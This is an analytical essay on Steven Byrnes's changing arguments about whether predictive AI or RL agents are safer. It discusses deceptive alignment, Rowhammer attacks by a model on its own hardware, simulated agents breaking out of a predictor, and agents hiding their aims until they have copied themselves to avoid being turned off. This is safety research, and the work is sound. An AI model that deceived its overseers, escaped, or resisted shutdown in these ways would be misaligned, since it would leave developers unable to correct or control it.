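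Byrnes next recommended training by backpropagation, the method that computes gradients in neural networks, rather than by trial and error. He worried about tricks such as Rowhammer, in which a program reads certain memory cells so rapidly that it flips bits in neighbouring ones. A model might by chance develop a pattern of computation that corrupts the record of its own errors. Let *f(θ)* now stand for the loss that the designers intended, for a model with parameters *θ*, and *F(θ)* for the loss that the faulty computer records. Trial and error keeps whatever lowers *F*, including the corruption. Backpropagation calculates ∇*f* from the program's intended operations, which do not include flipping bits in nearby memory. A commenter first objected that gradient descent would reinforce any trick that improved the loss, but accepted the point once Byrnes had written it in this form. The protection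 is partial, since Rowhammer could also corrupt the gradient calculation, but Byrnes claimed that training would not then select for more reliable versions of the trick.

He also recommended that people not secretly read the model's beliefs and act on them. Suppose a model is trained on share prices while investors watch its internal predictions. They buy when it predicts a rise, so those predictions come true 90% of the time. But they dislike betting against shares, so they do nothing when it predicts a fall, and those predictions come true 50% of the time. (The example is Byrnes's, but the rates are invented.) After 100 predictions of each kind, 10 of the predicted rises and 50 of the predicted falls have been wrong, and prices have gone up 140 times out of 200. Training therefore pushes the model towards predicting rises. If it always predicts the more likely outcome, it will soon predict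 only rises and be right 90% of the time.

The drift in this example happens even though each price already exists when training compares it with the model's guess, so postdiction alone does not prevent it. The model's earlier beliefs influenced its later data through people it knows nothing about. Byrnes could not think of a resulting catastrophe that didn't sound far-fetched, but he considered the drift probably dangerous and certainly unwanted. Operators could leave the model alone until they have switched off learning for good, or keep their reactions out of its data. They could also tell the model what they have read and done, so that it learns that prices rose because people saw its beliefs and bought.

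That last option would have troubled Byrnes in 2019 because it teaches the model that its beliefs affect what it will observe, which was the starting point for manipulative prediction. By 2021, however, he saw manipulative prediction as part of "the long boring list of possible reasoning errors". He had taken it so seriously two years earlier because he wanted an iron-clad guarantee, which a single exception would ruin. He now expected an AGI to make the error mostly early in training and to correct it as it learned to monitor its own thinking. One commenter added that developers would want to fix it anyway, since it makes the system less capable. This is plausible where the error produces wrong answers that training can detect, but less reassuring for a question such as which solar-cell material to study, where no recorded answer exists to correct a biased choice.

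### Within-universe processing

Byrnes also replaced his 2019 idea of a "self-unaware" system, which he now considered badly named, with a distinction between two kinds of processing. In fourth-wall-breaking processing, which he wanted to rule out, an algorithm performs a step because of that step's anticipated effects in the outside world. In within-universe processing, every step happens for reasons internal to the intended algorithm. A physical robot that repeats a movement because the movement earned a reward is breaking the fourth wall, but a simulated robot trained the same way is not.

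A system can know a lot about itself and remain within-universe. Byrnes imagined a model that processes video and must also guess at each frame what its own artificial neurons did on the previous one. It might learn to predict some of its own activity without ever adjusting that activity to make the next frame easier. One commenter objected that every step of a computation has some effect on the outside world. Byrnes answered that a butterfly in Mexico may cause a tornado in Kansas, but the tornado doesn't help explain why the butterfly flapped its wings.

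Byrnes acknowledged that the barrier might be imperfect. Some people who suspect they live in a simulation may try to influence whoever is running it, so fourth-wall-breaking behaviour can arise from ordinary thought. He guessed that this leap would be harder for a predictor than for people, because people already choose actions for their consequences and a predictor has no incentive to consider its processing steps in that way. He said the argument was not rigorous.

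### Could a deceptive model arise because it is simple?

The most serious objection came from a commenter who was apparently Evan Hubinger, lead author of a 2019 paper on learned optimisation, in which training produces a model that itself searches for ways to meet some objective. Byrnes had argued that such a search is harmless in a predictor if it only looks for better ways to predict. Hubinger replied that the model might be deceptive, meaning that it has a goal of its own and performs well in training so that training won't change that goal. Hubinger expected deception mainly because a deceptive model could be simpler than an honest one, and training tends to find simple models. A deceptive model could arise even if training never rewarded it for affecting the world, so Byrnes's argument from incentives would not rule it out.

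Byrnes found this convincing for robots trained by reinforcement learning. A robot that runs a factory has to negotiate with suppliers, repair itself and plan ahead. Since it needs those abilities anyway, the simplest successful model might combine them with a very simple goal, such as turning its camera image white, and make products only as a means to that goal. But guessing hidden words does not require planning in the real world, so Byrnes expected a model that cannot plan to be simpler than one that can, and just as accurate. He also raised the objection that once a model can model the world and search over strategies, the ability to plan may add no complexity. Hubinger confirmed that this was basically the objection, and Byrnes said he disagreed but was not very certain.

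This was the central disagreement between the two, and neither offered evidence to settle it. Hubinger, posting as evhub, had made a related argument in the John_Maxwell thread. He argued that if a predictor must model itself to predict the data, a network that uses the same machinery for predicting and for representing itself is smaller than one that stores the information twice. Predicting people's plans also requires some representation of planning, which counts against Byrnes's claim that a good predictor could do without it. But the predictor would not necessarily use this machinery to choose its own outputs.

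### Cohen and Hutter on imitation learners

In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* (*AI Magazine*, 2025), Cohen and Hutter defended this distinction between representing plans and carrying them out. The paper concerns systems trained to predict what a human would do. They argued that because no human has ever gained total control over humanity, a system that did would be an extremely poor imitation. They concluded that anyone who predicts such an outcome must explain carefully how training would fail so badly, and they rejected six existing explanations.

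In one of them, a goal-directed process inside the predictor steers its attention and realises that it could predict better by seizing resources. Cohen and Hutter compare two models the process might have of its own actions. In one, the actions affect only the present computation. In the other, they change the state of a particular computer on Earth and can have effects beyond it. Until the process first escapes, both models fit everything it has experienced. The second is more complex because it has to specify how every possible action would alter that computer, and even complete knowledge of Earth would include only the actions actually taken. The process should therefore settle on the simpler model and never look for a way out.

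This is an argument for Byrnes's hunch about within-universe processing. It is weaker for a predictor trained on thousands of papers about AI systems, computer hardware and security flaws, because that predictor already has most of the parts of the more complex model, and the remaining part may not be very large.

Their answer to the deceptive-alignment argument is better. A deceptive imitator must contain one part that predicts what a human would do and a scheming part that decides whether to output that prediction. Throughout training, the scheming part only passes the prediction on. They write that "a rock could do that", so training should gradually repurpose its parameters to improve the predictions. This holds even if learning to predict also produces planning abilities, because deciding whether to cooperate still doesn't make the predictions more accurate. Cohen and Hutter concede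 that the argument depends on the network's architecture and becomes more complicated when the two parts share parameters.

Their conclusion covers less than Byrnes originally wanted, because they derive safety from resemblance to humans and he hoped for cures that no human had found. Their conclusion also does not extend to a predictor that developers have trained further by reinforcement learning. Developers commonly penalise such a system for straying too far from the original predictor, but Cohen, Hutter and colleagues showed in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2025) that this penalty does not reliably control the resulting agent.

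### A dangerous agent inside the predictor

A harmless predictor might still simulate a dangerous person. Byrnes imagined himself as someone who looks for evidence that he lives in a simulation and would try to break out if he found any. A world-model that simulated him in enough detail might carry out the operations he would try, including a Rowhammer attack on the computer running it. Byrnes called the logic "pretty sound". He was mildly optimistic because his world-model would do only limited computation before passing its results to the rest of the AGI, and because a well-aligned AGI could learn not to emulate hostile minds step by step. A commenter replied that a simulated hostile agent might take over early in training, before the AGI was competent enough to protect itself, and Byrnes agreed that there would be a race.

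Cohen and Hutter point out that a simulated planner only produces a plan. If a predictor simulates someone deciding which emails to send, the simulation produces values in memory but doesn't send the emails. Byrnes's prisoner is a harder case because his plan is about the memory itself. But he would have to control the exact pattern of memory access that his own simulation produces, and a predictor that models people only roughly wouldn't let him do that.

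### The 2026 version of the argument

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) now makes the most developed case for training on fixed data. It proposes a predictor that estimates the probability that statements are true, given a fixed dataset. Most text enters the dataset as a record that somebody made a claim, and the predictor must infer separately whether the claim is true. This addresses the complaint that a text predictor only repeats what people would say, although the paper specifies what the labelling must achieve without giving an algorithm for it.

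They require training to be "consequence-invariant", meaning that nothing in training depends on what happens after the predictor's answers reach the world. Developers therefore also can't choose among saved versions of the model by how well each performed after release. Byrnes's advice about backpropagation didn't rule this out, since picking the most successful version is trial and error even if backpropagation trained every candidate.

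To handle self-fulfilling predictions, the predictor estimates what would happen if its operators released each possible forecast. If several would come true, separate code chooses among them using criteria that people wrote and can inspect. In the bank example, the criteria could favor the forecast in which the bank survives.

Bengio and colleagues also address dangerous predictors that arise without any reward. They prove a bound of the form

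P(dangerous predictor) ≤ C × R.

Here *R* is the largest share of dangerous predictors at any single level of training loss, counted over the random starting distribution. *C* is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If *R* were one in a million and *C* were 100 (invented figures), the chance of a dangerous predictor would be at most one in 10,000. They argue that *R* is tiny because serious harm would require the predictor to underestimate danger in a coordinated way across many questions, whether the cause was a hidden planner or a simulated schemer. They expect *C* to be small because training contains no signal that favours harm.

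The theorem shows how the two quantities combine, but the argument that each is small remains informal, and Hubinger's objection applies to that argument. Coordinated errors are rare if each must occur independently, but a single simple goal inside the model could produce all of them at once. If random starting points or gradient descent favour simple models strongly enough, *R* or *C* could be much larger than a count of the separate errors suggests.

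## Why Byrnes came to think AGI needs reinforcement learning

Even a predictor that never chose its answers for their effects would make the world safer only if people settled for it instead of building agents and it could do the work they wanted from AGI. In 2019, Byrnes argued that people could agree to stop at oracles, and he hoped that oracles trained by prediction would be capable enough, but he later came to doubt both ideas.

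### The dispute over competitiveness

The pseudonymous writer Gwern had made the case against stopping at oracles in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016). Part of the case is economic. If people have to approve everything an AI suggests, they become the bottleneck as the AI gets faster. Let *h* be the share of a decision's time that the human takes, and suppose the AI's part becomes *s* times faster. The whole process then speeds up by a factor of

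1 / (h + (1 − h)/s),

which never exceeds 1/h. In Gwern's example, a person overseeing a high-frequency trading program accounts for half the delay, so no improvement to the program can make it trade more than twice as fast. Removing the person can.

Gwern also argued that agents will be more intelligent than tools. A system that can act can choose which data to learn from, how long to think about a question and which experiment to run next. Gwern added a short proof that the best agent is at least as good as the best tool, since an agent can always decline to act and just answer questions. The proof assumes that the agent can learn when acting doesn't help. It also doesn't show how much better the agent would be, and a tool somewhat worse than an agent might still be good enough to find a cure for cancer.

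In a separate LessWrong discussion, a commenter similarly argued that self-supervised learning doesn't solve the exploration problem, which is how to decide what to try to learn something new. The commenter thought that anyone who worked on exploration would end up with something like RL. Another commenter replied that a system can use active learning to pick informative examples for itself without RL. That is true, but it would not have helped Byrnes, because his safety argument required the designers to fix all the training data in advance.

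Byrnes answered Gwern in *In defense of Oracle (“Tool”) AI research* (2019), which assumes that somebody has already worked out how to build an honest oracle. He wrote that if the oracle is too weak, people can ask it how to build a stronger one or a safe agent. He argued that they will need an international agreement in any case, because a less restrained version of any safe AGI will be able to do more, so they might as well agree to stop at oracles.

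He thought such an agreement would also be easier to keep. A rogue employee could free a restrained agent by deleting the code that makes it ask permission, whereas turning an oracle into an agent would probably take more technical work. Inspectors could also check that an AGI only puts pixels on a screen more easily than they could judge whether an agent's impact was low enough. Byrnes's fifth reply, which he said he hated, was that oracles might only need to last until better ideas had replaced all current thinking about AI.

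A commenter, apparently the researcher Kaj Sotala, doubted that the rule about pixels would help much. The commenter argued that people who technically remain in the loop may make little difference, and that removing them often brings an advantage, such as faster reactions. There is also no clear border between narrow AI and AGI, so a company that has profited from every upgrade to its systems will insist that the next one is still narrow AI, especially if a competitor is about to make the same upgrade. Byrnes replied that he had only compared the difficulty of two agreements, and conceded that the comparison doesn't matter if both are impossible.

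In 2022, he wrote in a note added to the essay that it contained errors and no longer reflected his thinking. His point about a technological barrier has held up least well, because developers have since turned text predictors into agents by training them further with RL and connecting them to other software.

### Why prediction might not be enough

Byrnes later added a note to his main August 2019 essay as well, saying he was no longer excited about its approach. The note points to a passage from April 2021 explaining that he had stopped expecting a purely self-supervised tool to be very competent. He doubted that it could help solve the alignment problem, or that it would be good enough for people to agree never to build anything more capable.

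Byrnes distinguishes easy questions from hard ones. The answers to easy questions simply come to mind, and GPT-3 produces its answers this way. To answer a harder question, a thinker has to break it into parts, brainstorm, notice dead ends and try something else. Each step is a choice about what to think next. Someone looking at a differential equation, for example, might try differentiating both sides or ask whether it can be rewritten as a linear algebra problem.

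An AI system can't try every possible train of thought, and usually nobody can tell it which one it should have followed, even afterwards. So it has to try different ways of thinking and learn from experience which ones tend to work. Byrnes compared this to learning to win a video game, and concluded that it requires reinforcement learning. He added in a related discussion that value also has to pass from goals to subgoals. For example, an inventor who wants a better microscope may realise that a smaller laser would make one possible, and must then start to value the smaller laser.

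A commenter objected that a system could imitate people who already solve problems. If it predicted mathematicians well enough, it would predict which intermediate results they would try to prove, and an automatic theorem prover could then prove them. Byrnes answered that humanity began with no mathematics to copy and had to search for every pattern it now uses. He pointed out that a chess program trained to predict human moves plays about as well as humans, while one trained by RL can play much better.

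This is a good argument that something has to search for new ways of thinking, but a weaker one that a predictor can't learn to search without RL. People have written down many worked problems, including their false starts, and a system can pick up some of their habits by predicting that text. Byrnes was not certain either. He mentioned that someone had recently tried to talk him back into pure supervised learning and left him mostly confused.

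### The predictor as part of an agent

By 2021, Byrnes expected AGI to use model-based RL, in which a system plans with a learned model of the world. His design has four parts:

- The world-model learns by prediction, as in his 2019 proposal.
- The value function estimates how good an idea, situation or plan is.
- The planner proposes actions and thoughts, and the system carries out those with high value.
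- The reward function is code that the programmers write. Its output trains the value function.

The world-model, value function and planner all go on learning after the AGI is in use. Byrnes assumed that the value function would learn by some generalisation of temporal-difference learning. In the basic version, a system that moves from situation *s* to situation *s′* and receives reward *r* adjusts its estimate by

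V(s) ← V(s) + α[r + γV(s′) − V(s)],

where *α* sets the size of the adjustment and *γ*, usually just below 1, discounts later rewards. Value therefore spreads backwards from rewards to whatever tends to precede them. In Byrnes's example, a person puts on their shoes because they picture themselves eating candy ten minutes later. After many trips to the store, putting on the shoes has acquired a value of its own, and the person no longer needs to picture the candy.

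Byrnes expected such an AGI to have the wrong goals by default. The reward function may not capture what the designers want. Far more people work on learning algorithms than on rewards, so he predicted that researchers would use simple rewards, such as a reward for solving mathematics problems correctly, and then proceed by trial and error.

The value function may also not match the reward function, because the two take different inputs. A reward function might depend only on whether somebody has pressed a button, while the value function applies to anything the AGI can think of, including the idea of tampering with its own rewards. The AGI's values may also shift when its concepts change. Byrnes imagined an AGI that is scrupulously helpful for seven years, then reads a philosophy book, concludes that everything is conscious, and stops valuing people above ants.

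A commenter, apparently Demski, objected to Byrnes's original statement that the value function might differ from the reward function. The two should differ, because the reward function gives the reward at a single moment and the value function estimates the total reward to come. For example, if a child is rewarded for being high up, a child at the top of a slide is receiving a large reward but can expect very little more. Byrnes accepted the correction and now compares the value function with the sum of the rewards.

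RL research seems to be going well despite these problems. In *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”* (2026), Byrnes explains that researchers train an agent, see what it does, turn it off if they don't like the result, and adjust the reward. He expects this to stop working once an agent can plan around being turned off, perhaps by hiding its aims until it has copied itself elsewhere. That moment could be less dangerous if weaker agents have already tried and failed to deceive their developers, because the developers will have had some chance to learn from the attempts.

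### Learning and steering in the brain

Byrnes based this design on his picture of the brain. In *My computational framework for the brain* (2020), he described a neocortex that starts as a blank slate and learns to predict its inputs. In his account, the subcortex is full of inborn circuits and trains the neocortex by sending it rewards. He later redrew the boundary slightly and renamed the two parts the Learning Subsystem and the Steering Subsystem, which are the basis of his 2022 series on brain-like AGI.

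This arrangement raises the question of how the subcortex can send the right rewards. Someone who has lost a bet and can't repay a loan shark is in serious trouble, but the subcortex has no concept of a bet or a debt. Byrnes suggested that it gets information in two ways. It has its own crude senses, which detect things like faces, snakes and long drops. It also receives some of the neocortex's outputs, so it can react when a person imagines pain or sees someone else in pain.

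According to the revised series, all human desires come directly or indirectly from these inborn rewards, including a hunger striker's desires for both food and freedom. Byrnes notes that if programmers fixed the reward of MuZero, DeepMind's game-playing RL program, at zero, it would produce random outputs forever and never start fighting for justice. He also cites separate small groups of cells in the rodent hypothalamus that control aggression and parenting. The MuZero example shows that an RL system needs some reward, but not that concern for justice depends on a specific inborn one. Many evolutionary psychologists, including Steven Pinker, would reject the premise that the cortex learns from scratch.

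If Byrnes is right, the main safety question is what to write in the reward function. He expects the wrong code to produce an AGI that doesn't care whether people live or die, and he says nobody knows what the right code would be. He hopes, among other things, to figure out how human social instincts work and build something similar into an AGI, perhaps without jealousy.

In 2021, he listed several ways this could fail. The instincts might develop properly only in a human body and a human community, and researchers might have no way to test their reconstruction until they had an AGI to test it on. In the 2026 revision, he also calls for research into new kinds of reward function in general. Byrnes does not expect a good upbringing to be enough, because an AGI that keeps learning in the real world will eventually settle on whatever behaviour suits its reward function there, much as grown children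 drop habits that only suited their parents' home.

Byrnes expects that brain-like AGI will probably kill everyone, and he does not recommend building it. He compares himself to people who work on earthquake safety.

### Why he says language models are not AGI

Byrnes uses "AGI" for a system that can do, without human help, what people and groups of people can do. His example is writing a business plan, founding a company and building it over several years to $1 billion in annual revenue. In the 2026 revision, he wrote that language models fell "wildly, comically short" of this. He thinks some enthusiasts overlook the gap because the models do so well on difficult exams.

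*Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026), where ASI stands for artificial superintelligence, connects this view to safety. Byrnes argues that there are only two practical ways for an AI to achieve impressive things, one of which is consequentialism, in which the AI searches for actions that bring about the future it prefers. RL and planning algorithms work like this, and he considers them ruthless by default. For example, if programmers try to teach such a system that lying is bad, it learns to avoid getting caught instead.

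The other way is to imitate people. A language model can write whatever word it predicts, so training it to predict human text makes it behave somewhat like the people who wrote it, most of whom are not ruthless. Byrnes believes that language models get nearly all their abilities this way, so he doesn't expect current ones to be ruthless. But he believes that imitation can't take an AI far beyond what humans already know. He thinks either language models will remain imitators and some other kind of AI will reach superintelligence, or developers will find a way to give language models the full power of consequentialism. He expects the first outcome, but expects ruthlessness in both cases.

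In *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn* (2026), Byrnes defends the claim about the limits of imitation by imagining a Transformer trained to predict the moves of an RL program as the program learns the video game Breakout over a million steps. The program improves by changing its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. The Transformer's weights are frozen once training ends, so it has to reproduce the effects of all those changes using only its temporary activity.

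An ideal learner that considered every possible algorithm would eventually discover the RL program, but a Transformer can only find the closest match among the computations it can perform with fixed weights. Byrnes concludes that a language model can imitate a person before or after a month of studying category theory, but can't imitate the process of learning well enough to apply it to an entirely new field. He thinks a group of human geniuses sealed in a datacentre for a century would develop new sciences and schools of philosophy, but language models would not.

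One reader of the ruthless-ASI essay replied that a model which fails this test is a poor imitation of a person. People invent new sciences, and they pursue goals without being ruthless because they have social instincts. If a model could learn the human process of discovery by imitation, it might learn the restraint too. Byrnes answered that any system that accumulates knowledge for centuries needs a way to select which new ideas to keep. He thinks this selection has to depend on results, and that it would gradually dilute whatever the model had learned from people. This seems plausible over centuries, but a model that kept its human habits for even a few years could do a lot of useful research, including research on alignment.

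Some people at Anthropic expect continual learning to be a smaller obstacle. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company had some evidence that it was not as difficult as it seemed. Sholto Douglas, an Anthropic researcher, predicted a satisfying solution in 2026. Byrnes might not accept the solutions they have in mind, since he does not count longer context windows or better note-taking as real continual learning.

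### The systems of 2026

Current systems combine the two kinds of training that Byrnes contrasted in 2019. Developers train them to predict text, then train them further by RL, and use them as agents. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. METR reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) that this horizon doubles about every 3.6 months on its tasks, which mostly involve software. It was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers. On METR's coding and optimisation tasks, models usually match or beat the skilled people tested.

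Byrnes gives prediction most of the credit for solving these problems, although the systems that solve them have had a good deal of RL, which seems to support his 2021 argument. In the ruthless-ASI essay, he cites several studies suggesting that RL adds less to language models than it appears to. A reader pointed out that RL makes up a growing share of training, so the older studies may not apply for long.

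Byrnes can't easily be right on both points. If most of what current models can do comes from prediction, then prediction can solve much harder problems than he expected in 2021. His 2021 argument looks stronger if those abilities come from RL, but then language models already depend on the kind of training he considers dangerous. METR's results don't show how much prediction and RL each contribute.

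In a 2026 discussion, Byrnes also predicted that language models would help invent the next kind of AI only in the way that software tools such as GitHub help, without greatly multiplying the intellectual labour available. Systems that can do a day of skilled programming count against this prediction, because they already supply a lot of labour. But inventing a new kind of AI also takes judgement about what to try. That judgement is harder to measure, though METR finds that models are improving on hard-to-score tasks too.

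Byrnes's claim about continual learning is still unsettled. If the time horizon kept doubling every 3.6 months, it would grow from 27 hours to 2,000 hours, or one working year, in less than two years. But a model might finish a year-long project using what it already knows and good notes, whereas in the sealed datacentre it would have to create new fields and build on them. In June 2026, Byrnes said he regretted writing that language models would "plateau". He now says they may keep improving at some things, as chess programs do, but always be bad at others that matter more. Rising scores can't be used to refute this unless he says in advance which tasks he means. The clearest one he has named is the billion-dollar company.

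### Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio and colleagues still hope to get the benefits of advanced AI without building agents. In 2025, they proposed a "Scientist AI" in which one part generates theories to explain observations and another uses those theories to answer questions. Both parts account for uncertainty. Scientists could use the system to speed up their research, and developers could use it as a guardrail that estimates the risk of harm from an agent's next action and blocks the action if the risk is too high. The group's 2026 work on a disinterested predictor added conditions for training such a system safely.

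Byrnes argues that AGI needs RL because a system has to learn which trains of thought are productive. He may be right, but the reward need not depend on anything that happens in the world. Trainers could reward the system for finding theories that fit data they had already collected. It would then get better at reasoning without learning that influencing people brings reward. People would still have to run new experiments, and nobody knows how far such a system could get between experiments.

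Byrnes's remaining objection is about competition. In the 2026 revision, he writes that an AGI with no preferences about the future would accomplish little, and that a less careful company would soon outcompete the AGI's makers. He had rejected a similar argument from Gwern in 2019. The objection is weaker against the guardrail, because companies could use the guardrail alongside their agents, and an automatic check is much faster than a human one.
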